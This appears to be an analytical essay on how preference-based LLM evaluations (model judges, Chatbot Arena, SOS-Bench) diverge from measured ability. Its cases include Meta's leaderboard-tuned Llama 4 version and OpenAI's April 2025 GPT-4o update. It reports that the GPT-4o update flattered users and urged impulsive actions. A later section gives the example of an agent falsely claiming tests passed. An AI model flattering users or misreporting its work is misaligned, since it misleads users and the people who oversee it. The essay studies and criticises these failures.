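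Formatting still strongly affects the judges' choices. *Judging the Judges* gave them pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists and bold text. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version. On a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose it 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough to suggest that the judges exaggerate a mild human preference.

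A judge may also favour its own answers. In a small test by Dubois and colleagues, Mistral Large won 32.7% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo when GPT-4 Turbo judged, and 45.5% when Mistral Large judged. But the other models also had higher win rates against GPT-4 Turbo when Mistral Large judged, and it still ranked two competitors above itself.

To separate self-preference from quality, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval requests. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally good ones by other models, in both orders. The measure of bias is

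$$\beta=\rho-\rho_{\text{null}}$$

where ρ is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times. ρ_null is the share of pairs from other models in which it chose an answer, picked in advance by the researchers, both times.

| Judge | Chose its own answer (ρ) | Chose the picked answer (ρ_null) | Bias (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 |
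| Grok 4 Fast | 0.373 | 0.337 | +0.035 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 |

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others, and three had no clear bias. Stronger models were not reliably fairer.

Subtracting ρ_null doesn't remove the effect of a judge's general taste in style, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The baseline uses each pair of outside answers in both directions, so whichever answer the judge prefers, the pair adds one success and one failure. A judge that always chooses the longer answer and always writes the longest one has a ρ of 1, a ρ_null of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5, even if it can't tell which answer is its own. The subtraction corrects for verdicts that change with the order of the answers, but the result still includes the judge's preference for its own style.

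Finetuning a model on a judge's answers may raise the model's win rate without making it more capable, whether the judge recognises its own work or just favours that style of writing. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges also favoured models from their own family and models that behave similarly. Using a judge from a different family or combining several judges helps to limit this bias. Yang and colleagues reduced it by 31.5% on average by having the judge vote separately on five qualities and taking the majority.

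### The same finetunes on SOS-Bench

To find out whether preference scores follow other measures, Feuer and colleagues compared the results of eight leading models on four leaderboards. LiveBench and HELM mostly use questions with known answers, while Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena rely on preferences:

| Pair | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
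| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Tests of the same kind agree more with each other than with tests of the other kind. But with only eight models, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.51 runs from about −0.3 to 0.9 by the usual approximation, which covers everything from mild disagreement to a near-perfect match. Benchmark studies often leave out this uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

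The researchers' main evidence comes from SOS-Bench, which combines 19 existing benchmarks with 152,380 test items in total. It has three scores, for world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They tested Llama 3 8B after SFT on three different datasets, and again after DPO on a further 60,000 or so preference pairs:

| SFT data | Stage | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
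|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 mix | SFT | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| | SFT and DPO | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie | SFT | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| | SFT and DPO | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat | SFT | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| | SFT and DPO | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

With Magpie, a dataset of synthetic conversations, DPO more than doubled the Arena-Hard score while world knowledge fell by 1.8 points. The loss is small but exceeds the margin of error, which is about half a point on each score. The changes in instruction following are all within the margin of error. Safety clearly improved only with Magpie.

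A comparison of the SFT datasets gives even stronger evidence against the judge. Two versions of the same base model were finetuned, one on Tülu 2 and the other on Magpie. The Tülu 2 version scored higher on all three SOS-Bench measures, both before and after DPO. On Arena-Hard, the Magpie version's score was about four times as high before DPO and three times as high afterwards. A developer who chose between the datasets by Arena-Hard score would have picked the one that led to less knowledge, worse instruction following and lower safety.

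World knowledge doesn't have to fall when preference scores rise. ORPO, a preference optimisation method that needs no reference model, raised UltraChat's world knowledge score from 23.2 to 23.6 and its instruction-following score from 41.4 to 42.9, although its safety score fell by nearly five points. In Tülu 3, DPO considerably improved the two smaller models' mathematics. The effect on capability apparently depends on the training data and method. Feuer and colleagues used Arena-Hard's standard scores. Repeating their comparison with style control would show how much of Magpie's lead comes from length and formatting.

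In SFT, the three SOS-Bench scores generally rose with the size of the dataset, while Arena-Hard was the exception. This is further evidence against the idea that a thousand examples are enough. The variety of the data seemed to matter too. The researchers compared general mixes with datasets for a single skill:

| Finetuning data | Examples | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct (general) | 3.0 million | 18.3 | 13.8 |
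| Bagel (general) | 4.0 million | 18.6 | 10.7 |
| Replete Coder (coding) | 2.8 million | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| Code Llama 3 (coding) | 0.8 million | 9.3 | 3.7 |
| Numina-CoT (mathematics) | 0.86 million | 5.3 | 13.0 |
| MetaMath (mathematics) | 0.4 million | 12.6 | 3.3 |

Both general mixes beat both coding datasets at coding. Feuer and colleagues conclude that broad training works better than specialist training, even in the specialist subject. The table supports this less firmly than they suggest, because Numina-CoT practically equalled the best general mix in mathematics, and the coding test has only 130 questions, with margins of error of up to seven points. MetaMath did better in coding than in mathematics, which is strange and may point to a problem with answer formats. In a separate check, using the wrong chat template (the fixed text that marks who is speaking) cut one Mistral model's average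 from 14.1 to 3.8.

The datasets also differ in size, and Bagel's recipe included preference optimisation. In the cleaner removal experiments on Tülu 3, specialist mathematics data helped as part of a broad mix, so it is probably better to add such data to general training than to replace general training with it.

### What SOS-Bench means by alignment

Feuer and colleagues call a model more honest if it scores higher on world knowledge, more helpful if it follows instructions better, and more harmless if it does better on the safety tests. The world knowledge score also includes coding, mathematics and logic puzzles, so it measures capability. They argue that a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it, but the score doesn't show whether a model lies about what it knows or admits what it doesn't know. The Magpie model scored lower on these tests after DPO, which doesn't mean it became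 less honest.

The safety score also depends partly on capability. One of its tests, WMDP, covers knowledge that could help someone build weapons, and SOS-Bench gives a higher score for more wrong answers, so a model can raise its safety score slightly by knowing less. Another test, BBQ, measures social bias and provides 58,500 of the roughly 129,000 safety questions.

The finding that judge scores don't track "alignment" thus mostly means that they don't track capability and instruction following among these models. This still matters to anyone who treats a rising win rate as evidence of a more capable model. But the finding depends on one judge benchmark and small models, and the researchers warn against assuming that every such benchmark behaves the same way.

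### Preference and ability across models

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) seem to have found the opposite. In *Safetywashing*, they argue that scores on tests of human preference track general ability so closely that developers can present more capable models as safer ones, the practice named in the title.

They first needed a single score for general ability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and MATH, in a table B with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores would not dominate. Principal component analysis then finds the weights v that spread the models out as much as possible:

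$$v=\underset{\lVert v\rVert=1}{\arg\max}\;\text{Var}(Bv),\qquad c_i=\sum_j B_{ij}v_j$$

The number c_i is the capability score of model i. Because the benchmarks mostly rise and fall together, it works much like a weighted average. It ran from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for the large Mixtral 8x22B, and it captured 70.8% of the variation in the table. The researchers then calculated its rank correlation with other tests:

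| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Preferences of a model judge | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | Preferences of people | 62.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Resistance to sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's view | −66.8% |

Ren and colleagues conclude that preference tests largely measure capability. Their standard for comparison is the average correlation between two capability benchmarks, 67.5%. But a combined capability score has less noise than a single benchmark, so it should correlate better with other tests. If the combined score captures 70.8% of the variation in the benchmarks, a typical capability benchmark has a correlation of about √0.708, or 84%, with it. By that standard, MT-Bench comes close to being another capability test, while Chatbot Arena clearly also measures something else.

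The last two rows of the table show that TruthfulQA scores rose with capability, even though the test's name suggests that it measures honesty. Resistance to sycophancy fell as capability rose, so the more capable models of the time flattered their users more. A model can therefore improve on preference tests and on TruthfulQA while becoming less candid.

Much of the disagreement with Feuer and colleagues is about how to describe nearly the same number. They report correlations of 0.65 and 0.68 between Chatbot Arena and two leaderboards whose questions have right answers, and call them relatively weak. Ren and colleagues report 62.1% for Chatbot Arena and call it high.

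The rest depends on which models are in the comparison. Suppose a judge's score is the sum of ability C and style S, and that the two are independent across models. If σ_C and σ_S are their standard deviations, the correlation between the score and ability is

$$\frac{\sigma_C}{\sqrt{\sigma_C^2+\sigma_S^2}}$$

When ability varies twice as much as style, as it might between a tiny model and a very large one, the correlation between the two scores is 0.89. Among finetuned versions of one base model, ability might vary only a fifth as much as style, and the correlation is then 0.20, even though the judge's standard is the same. If training improves style but slightly harms ability, as DPO did for the Magpie model, the two scores will move in opposite directions.

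A preference ranking can therefore help someone choose between a weak and a strong model but be a poor way to choose between two finetuning recipes. Neither study tested this explanation directly. Doing so would require applying the same judges and tests to many base models, with several finetuned versions of each.

### Gemma 2 before and after SimPO

One such pair of versions has been the subject of closer study. SimPO, another form of preference optimisation without a reference model, made Google's Gemma 2 9B considerably more popular. Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, list its gains in Chatbot Arena rating points over the ordinary instruction-tuned version:

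| Category | Gain | Gain after style control |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | +20 | +15 |
| Instruction following | +12 | +8 |
| Coding | +19 | +6 |
| Mathematics | +10 | −12 |

Correcting for style shrinks the gain in coding by two thirds and turns the gain in mathematics into a loss. Most of the overall gain remains, so countable features such as length and formatting don't explain all of it. All these differences are modest, since a 20-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 53%.

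The researchers looked inside the two models for an explanation. They used a crosscoder, a small network that learns a shared dictionary of features, which are patterns of internal activity that may correspond to a topic or a kind of behaviour. Each feature j has one vector in each model, and the length of the vector shows how strongly the model uses the feature. They compared the vectors with

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^{(2)}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{(1)}\rVert}{\max\!\big(\lVert d_j^{(1)}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{(2)}\rVert\big)}+1\right)$$

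which is 0 for a feature found only in the first model, 1 for a feature found only in the second, and 0.5 for one that both use equally.

The direct comparison found no features unique to either model. Most values lay between 0.3 and 0.6. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that SimPO may have changed the model's surface preferences without creating new internal concepts. This fits the idea that preference optimisation mostly reweights existing behaviour. But they examined only one layer, and a crosscoder can miss small differences.

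They then compared each version with the base model and found 113 features unique to the ordinary version and 92 unique to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus sorted these features into categories using examples of text that activated them. The share of features for following instructions and templates rose by 151.7%, and the share for safety rose by 32.8%. The share for specialised skills such as code and mathematics fell by 17.4%, and the share for managing hallucinations, or made-up facts, fell by 68.5%.

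These percentages make small differences look large. The published shares fit totals of 112 and 89 features. On those totals, the 32.8% rise in safety features is a change from 18 of 112 to 19 of 89, the 151.7% rise in instruction features matches a change from one to two, and the fall in hallucination features matches a change from four to one. Differences this small could easily come from how the crosscoder divided up the features or how Claude labelled them. The null result of the direct comparison is more informative, and the maths rating remains the best sign that SimPO made the answers more attractive without making them better.

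### Predicting preferences from questions with right answers

If preference and ability overlap only partly, some questions with right answers may predict preferences better than others. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) looked for such questions using the results of 4,576 models. They learned a weight for each of 21,065 questions from five benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and MATH.

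If x_{im} is model i's result on question m and w_m is the question's weight, the model's new score is s_i. Training chooses the weights that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(w)=\sum_{i\succ j}\log\!\left(1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}\right),\qquad s_i=\sum_m w_m x_{im}$$

where the first sum covers all pairs in which model i ranks above model j. Each term is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability that i beats j, so this is the usual method for training a reward model, applied to test results instead of text.

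The researchers learned the weights from smaller models and then tried to rank models with at least 70 billion parameters. These are the rank correlations with the preferences of several reward models:

| Preference | All questions equal | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
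| Honesty (DPA) | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

An ordinary average of the benchmarks barely predicted how the reward models would rank the large models. With learned weights, the same benchmark results predicted the ranking fairly well in three of the four cases. When the researchers included models down to 30 billion parameters, the ordinary average's correlation with ArmoRM's helpfulness ranking rose from 0.15 to 0.33. This is consistent with a wider range of ability strengthening the link between benchmark results and preference, although the margins of error overlap.

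Reward models, rather than people, supplied the preferences for these rankings by scoring answers to IFEval's prompts. The "honesty" ranking is therefore based on how honest a reward model rated the answers, not on whether they were honest. The method needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to work well. A high weight on a question only means that preferred models tend to answer it correctly, possibly because they share a developer or a training dataset. In that case, teaching another model to answer the question would not make its answers more popular.

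## Llama 4 and GPT-4o in 2025: tuning to users' votes and ratings

A model judge is a cheap substitute for human opinion, but companies with enough users can tune their models to what people choose. Two such attempts went wrong in April 2025. Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick with a high Chatbot Arena rating that came from a different version of the model. OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users, and withdrew it within days.

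### From votes to a rating

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, type their own requests and vote for one of two models or declare a tie, without knowing which models they are comparing. *Chatbot Arena* reported more than 240,000 votes after the first several months.

A logistic regression turns the votes into ratings. For comparison i, Y_i is 1 if the model on the left wins and 0 if it loses. X_i has one entry per model, which is +1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all others. The regression finds the strengths β that make the recorded votes most probable under the Bradley–Terry model. Multiplying a strength by 174 converts it to rating points.

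Style control adds a second list, Z_i, which describes how the two answers differ in form. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that then ran the platform, gives the full regression:

$$\hat\beta,\hat\gamma=\arg\min_{\beta,\gamma}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}\big(\sigma(X_i^\top\beta+Z_i^\top\gamma),\,Y_i\big)$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the regression gave to the actual result. The coefficients γ show how much each feature of style helps an answer to win, and β then estimates each model's strength with style held equal. The four features are length and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. Each is a relative difference, which for length is

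$$\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B}$$

before rescaling. An answer of 520 tokens against one of 500 gets 0.02, while 40 tokens against 20 gets 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.

Here is an invented example with two models and one feature, which is +1 when X's answer is longer and −1 when Y's is:

| | Comparisons | Won by X |
|---|---|---|
| X's answer is longer | 800 | 496 (62%) |
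| Y's answer is longer | 200 | 84 (42%) |
| All | 1,000 | 580 (58%) |

Without style control, a 58% win rate puts X 56 points ahead. With it, the strength difference β and the length effect γ must satisfy

$$\beta+\gamma=\ln\frac{62}{38}=0.49,\qquad \beta-\gamma=\ln\frac{42}{58}=-0.32$$

which gives β = 0.083 and γ = 0.41. If Y's rating stays at 1,200, X's drops from 1,256 to 1,214. X is still slightly better, but most of its lead came from writing the longer answer four times out of five.

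In the real votes of August 2024, length had a coefficient of 0.249, or about 43 rating points for each unit of the rescaled feature. Lists, headings and bold text had coefficients of 0.031 or less. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because long answers contain more lists. These are the effects on the rankings:

| Model | Ordinary rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
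|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

When the ranking controlled for both length and formatting, Grok-2 mini fell twelve places and GPT-4o mini fell five. Before the correction, these two small models had tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would be surprising if the ranking measured ability. But the top model kept its place, so a high rating does not have to come from length and formatting.

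LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational, so it can't separate padding from useful detail, and AlpacaEval's length control has the same limitation. Randomly assigning voters to longer or shorter versions of the same answer would show how much length itself affects their votes. LMSYS said it hoped to run such trials.

### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), reported a rating of 1417 on the Arena leaderboard for "an experimental chat version", which was different from the model people could download.

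The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) tracked both versions' Arena rankings. The experimental version ranked second, or fifth with style control. Arena then added the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April. Many of the models in between had nearly the same score, so the drop in rank exaggerates the difference in score.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, including the requests, answers and votes, so that people could judge for themselves. The experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025), Nathan Lambert, the first author of *Tülu 3*, called this version's character "juvenile" but said the downloadable version was "quite smart" and had a reasonable tone.

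Length and formatting explain only part of the experimental version's success, since it still ranked fifth after Arena corrected for them. Either its answers were better in substance, or voters liked something outside the four features in the correction, such as its tone. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended style control to emojis and sentiment because recent models on the platform had seemed more emotionally expressive. That correction would suit this model better, although counting emojis would still not detect empty praise.

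Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its own policies. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experiments with all kinds of versions and that this one was optimised for chat. Readers of the leaderboard had no way to know that the rating did not apply to the publicly available model, although the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and the entry's name included the word "Experimental".

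Some people also accused Meta of training on test questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied this. He said users were reporting uneven quality because some hosting services had not yet set the model up properly. That may explain some bad answers from the downloadable version, but it doesn't explain why Meta had entered a different model.

The downloadable Maverick did better on tests with right answers than in users' votes. *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks it 15th for capability among the 101 models Epoch AI tracked at the time. Artificial Analysis gave it 49 points on its index of seven tests, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and behind DeepSeek V3 with 53. It was clearly weak on long texts, scoring 28.1% on questions about stories of 120,000 tokens, against 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The smaller Llama 4 model, Scout, rose from 36 to 43 points on the Artificial Analysis index once the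 testers accepted "The best answer is A" as a valid format, so its first score had partly reflected how it formatted answers rather than its ability.

No matching results exist for the experimental version because outsiders could not run it. The case therefore shows that Meta could make a version of Maverick that voters liked much more, but not whether that version solved more or fewer problems. Grading the responses to requests with checkable answers in the published comparisons would give a rough answer.

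Meta's description of its training suggests that the company knew about the tension between capability and preference tuning. Meta wrote that SFT and DPO can restrict a model too much before reinforcement learning and lower its accuracy in reasoning, coding and mathematics. For Maverick, it therefore discarded more than half of its SFT data as too easy, relied mainly on reinforcement learning, and added a light round of DPO at the end to improve response quality. Meta did not explain in the announcement what it did differently for the chat version.

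### Private testing and the best of many

About three weeks after the release, *The Leaderboard Illusion* argued that Meta's choice of version was part of a wider practice. A company could test many versions under false names and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues counted 27 private Meta models on the platform in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Another 16 Meta models were on the separate leaderboard for images. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and the company's experience there prompted the study.

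Choosing the best of several results inflates a rating even when all the versions are equally good, because each measured rating is partly luck. If measured ratings follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the expected best of N is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max]=\mu+s\,e_N$$

where e_N is about 1.5 for 10 versions, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50. The gain depends far more on s than on N, and this is where the two sides part. The table adds the value of s that each published estimate implies:

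| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain in points | Implied s |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Leaderboard Illusion*, summary | 10 | About 100 | 65 |
| *The Leaderboard Illusion*, main text | 20 | About 50 | 27 |
| Arena's reply | 50 | About 11 | 5 |

The first two rows describe the same simulation and can't both be right, since more versions should bring a larger gain. LMArena, as the platform was called in 2025, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers chose the spread arbitrarily, so the simulation provides no evidence about actual ratings. LMArena's own figure of 11 points assumes 3,000 votes per version, and it adds that the advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

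Arena's figure is about right for the gain from luck alone. After 3,000 votes against opponents of similar strength, a rating has a standard deviation of roughly 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would gain about 14. The effect is larger with fewer votes. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B, which received 1,069 and 1,052 points, with four other models between them. They present this as evidence of an unfair advantage, but a 17-point gap is unremarkable when each rating has a margin of error of about 20 points.

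Singh and colleagues also entered two versions of Aya Vision 32B that really differed. Both were candidates for release, and each was slightly better on some benchmarks. They scored 1,097 and 1,059 points, with nine models between them. The margins of error still overlap slightly, but a 38-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. More votes would not remove the advantage of being able to choose the better of two different versions.

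LMArena considers it legitimate for a company to test several versions of a model and choose the most popular. It argues that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This is reasonable if "better" means that people prefer the model. But a company that picks the most popular of 27 versions has selected for whatever voters reward, including flattery and decoration. This selection works like preference optimisation with the public as the reward model, even if nobody trains on the votes.

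Companies can train on the data too. Every comparison on the platform sends the visitor's request to two developers, and Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all data. They finetuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times on the same amount of data, changing only the share that came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared its answers to Arena-Hard's prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

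| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 200 points on the rating scale, while general knowledge stayed level or fell slightly. LMArena correctly replies that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts with a model as the judge, so it doesn't prove that the same training would win over human voters. The experiment also used only one knowledge test, so it can't rule out gains in coding or mathematics. It does show that training on data from the platform can bring a large gain in preference with no gain in general knowledge.

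LMArena and the researchers also disagree less than it seems about open models' share of the platform. LMArena says the share is 40.9%, not the 8.8% the researchers report. But the 8.8% covers only fully open-source models. The researchers count open-weight models such as Llama separately, at 29.7%, and the two figures add up to 38.5%.

In response to the criticism, Arena promised to state that every company may test several versions before release, and to mark retired models. It also promised to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. The new votes help correct for lucky scores, but companies can still select the version that users like most. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a public limit on private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores.

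### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's problem with GPT-4o came from its own users' ratings. The company released an updated GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025, and by Sunday the 27th it had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before each conversation) that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

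The fault was sycophancy, which Cheng, Yu and colleagues, who built the ELEPHANT test for it, describe as agreeing with and flattering users, even when this makes the answer less correct. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), GPT-4o validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, as well as flattering users.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two published explanations, OpenAI said it had wanted to improve the model's default personality but gave too much weight to short-term feedback and didn't consider how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. The answers became "overly supportive but disingenuous".

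The second, published on 2 May, describes the training. OpenAI's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

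A small invented example shows how this can happen. Someone asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. Under the main signal a frank answer earns 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Users' ratings give the frank answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If w is the weight on users' ratings, the totals are

$$R_{\text{frank}}=0.8+0.5w,\qquad R_{\text{flattering}}=0.6+0.9w$$

Training favors the frank answer when w is below 0.5 and the flattering one when w is above it, even though neither signal has changed and the main one still scores the frank answer higher. Two separate changes that each raise w by 0.3 would pass a test individually but fail it when combined.

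OpenAI has not published its weights, and it calls this explanation an early assessment. Restoring the old model removed all the changes at once, so we can't tell from the recovery which one was responsible. Repeating the training with and without the thumbs signal would be a much better test. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect.

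### What the tests before launch measured

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage of a small group of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on expert testing | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
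| Test for sycophancy | – | None in the launch process |

The expert testers had not been told to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave the good numbers more weight than the testers' unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The evidence about the model's ability is limited but fairly reassuring. The offline evaluations included mathematics and coding, where a serious loss would probably have appeared. OpenAI published no scores from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot tell whether ability rose slightly, fell slightly or stayed the same. Nothing in either account suggests that the model had lost the ability to recognise a bad plan.

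Approval rose during the trial, at least among the people in it. But the trial was a poor check on this change because one of its measures, the share of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, was also what the new reward signal had trained the model to improve. A model that learned to win approval by flattering people would score well on that measure.

The update made the model's conduct less aligned, since the model was less honest about what it "thought" of users' ideas and less careful of their interests. It failed to meet OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published guide to how its models should behave, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy.

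Users' approval also depends on when they are asked. Someone may enjoy praise for an idea and feel misled by it a few days later. OpenAI's decision to withdraw the update drew partly on feedback from users after the release, so user feedback helped expose a mistake it had also encouraged. The company said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which would help it detect flattery that users come to resent, though it would still miss any they continue to enjoy.

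The problem extends beyond compliments. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human ratings can make people approve of a model's answers more without making the answers more correct.

OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a release over issues such as deception or personality based on testers' judgments, even when A/B tests look good. This is sensible because a tester who has tried many models may notice a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

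### The case for votes

Votes are still useful because no fixed test covers everything people ask a chatbot for, and test designers have to guess in advance what will matter. LMArena points out that its prompts and users keep changing, so models can't memorise the test. The prompts also reflect changes in use without any effort from the organisers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the share of prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and mathematics, coding and longer conversations also became more common.

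Many requests have no single correct answer. The quality of a wedding speech, for example, depends mostly on whether people like it, and votes measure that directly. Votes are least useful when voters can't easily check an answer, or when a pleasant answer is bad for the person who receives it.

The protection against memorising is partial. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. The voters' interests are also uneven. A sample of 33,000 prompts contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The platform also accepts no prompt longer than 12,000 characters, so a model could be excellent at analysing long contracts without ranking any higher for it.

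Changes in what users ask can also distort the ratings. A retired model keeps the rating it earned on older requests, and the regression still uses its old results to compare other models. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task. When the mix of tasks shifted and one model dropped out halfway, the final order of the four changed. They also found that Arena had almost stopped including 205 of 243 public models in new comparisons, so this could affect actual rankings, although the simulation doesn't show by how much.

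### Scoring conduct and flattery separately

By late 2026 the organisations that rank models had begun to score conduct separately. Arena's Alignment Index, from October 2026, counts unauthorised actions and false claims of completion in sessions where models work as agents. Users who vote on the final answer can easily miss both. If a coding agent reports that all tests pass when it never ran them, the report looks better than an honest admission, and the user may reward it. Counting such claims requires a record of what the agent did, which an ordinary comparison of two answers lacks.

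Artificial Analysis's PersonalityBench scores flattery separately from intelligence, so readers can see a change like the one in GPT-4o, where flattery rises while ability may stay level. An index that averaged the two could stay the same or even improve after such a change.

A model's sycophancy score depends on which behavior the test measures. Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model on a benchmark of how easily models give in to factual objections, but as the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures how far a model protects the user's self-image. Both results can be true, since a model may abandon a correct answer when a user objects and still tell people frankly that they behaved badly.

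Sycophancy also varies with the topic of conversation. In figures from Anthropic that Willison quotes, an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people had asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier assessed whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged and gave praise in proportion to merit. It may make mistakes, and it is hard to say what a frank answer to a spiritual question would be. But a test made up mostly of factual questions would probably have missed the conversations in which flattery was most common.

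## Alignment training and ability measured side by side

OpenAI published measurements of both preference and ability for InstructGPT in 2022, but not for the GPT-4o update. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that people preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's answers to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the same kind of training lowered scores on several standard tests.

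### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

The roughly 40 contractors who supplied the training data preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. People whose rankings played no part in the training preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate.

The small model probably didn't know more than a model over a hundred times its size. Raters found that the InstructGPT models attempted the right task and followed explicit constraints more often than GPT-3. On tasks that required sticking to a supplied text, they invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

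The losses appeared in reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), in choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and in translating French into English. OpenAI called this an "alignment tax". To reduce it, the researchers mixed ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, which then maximised

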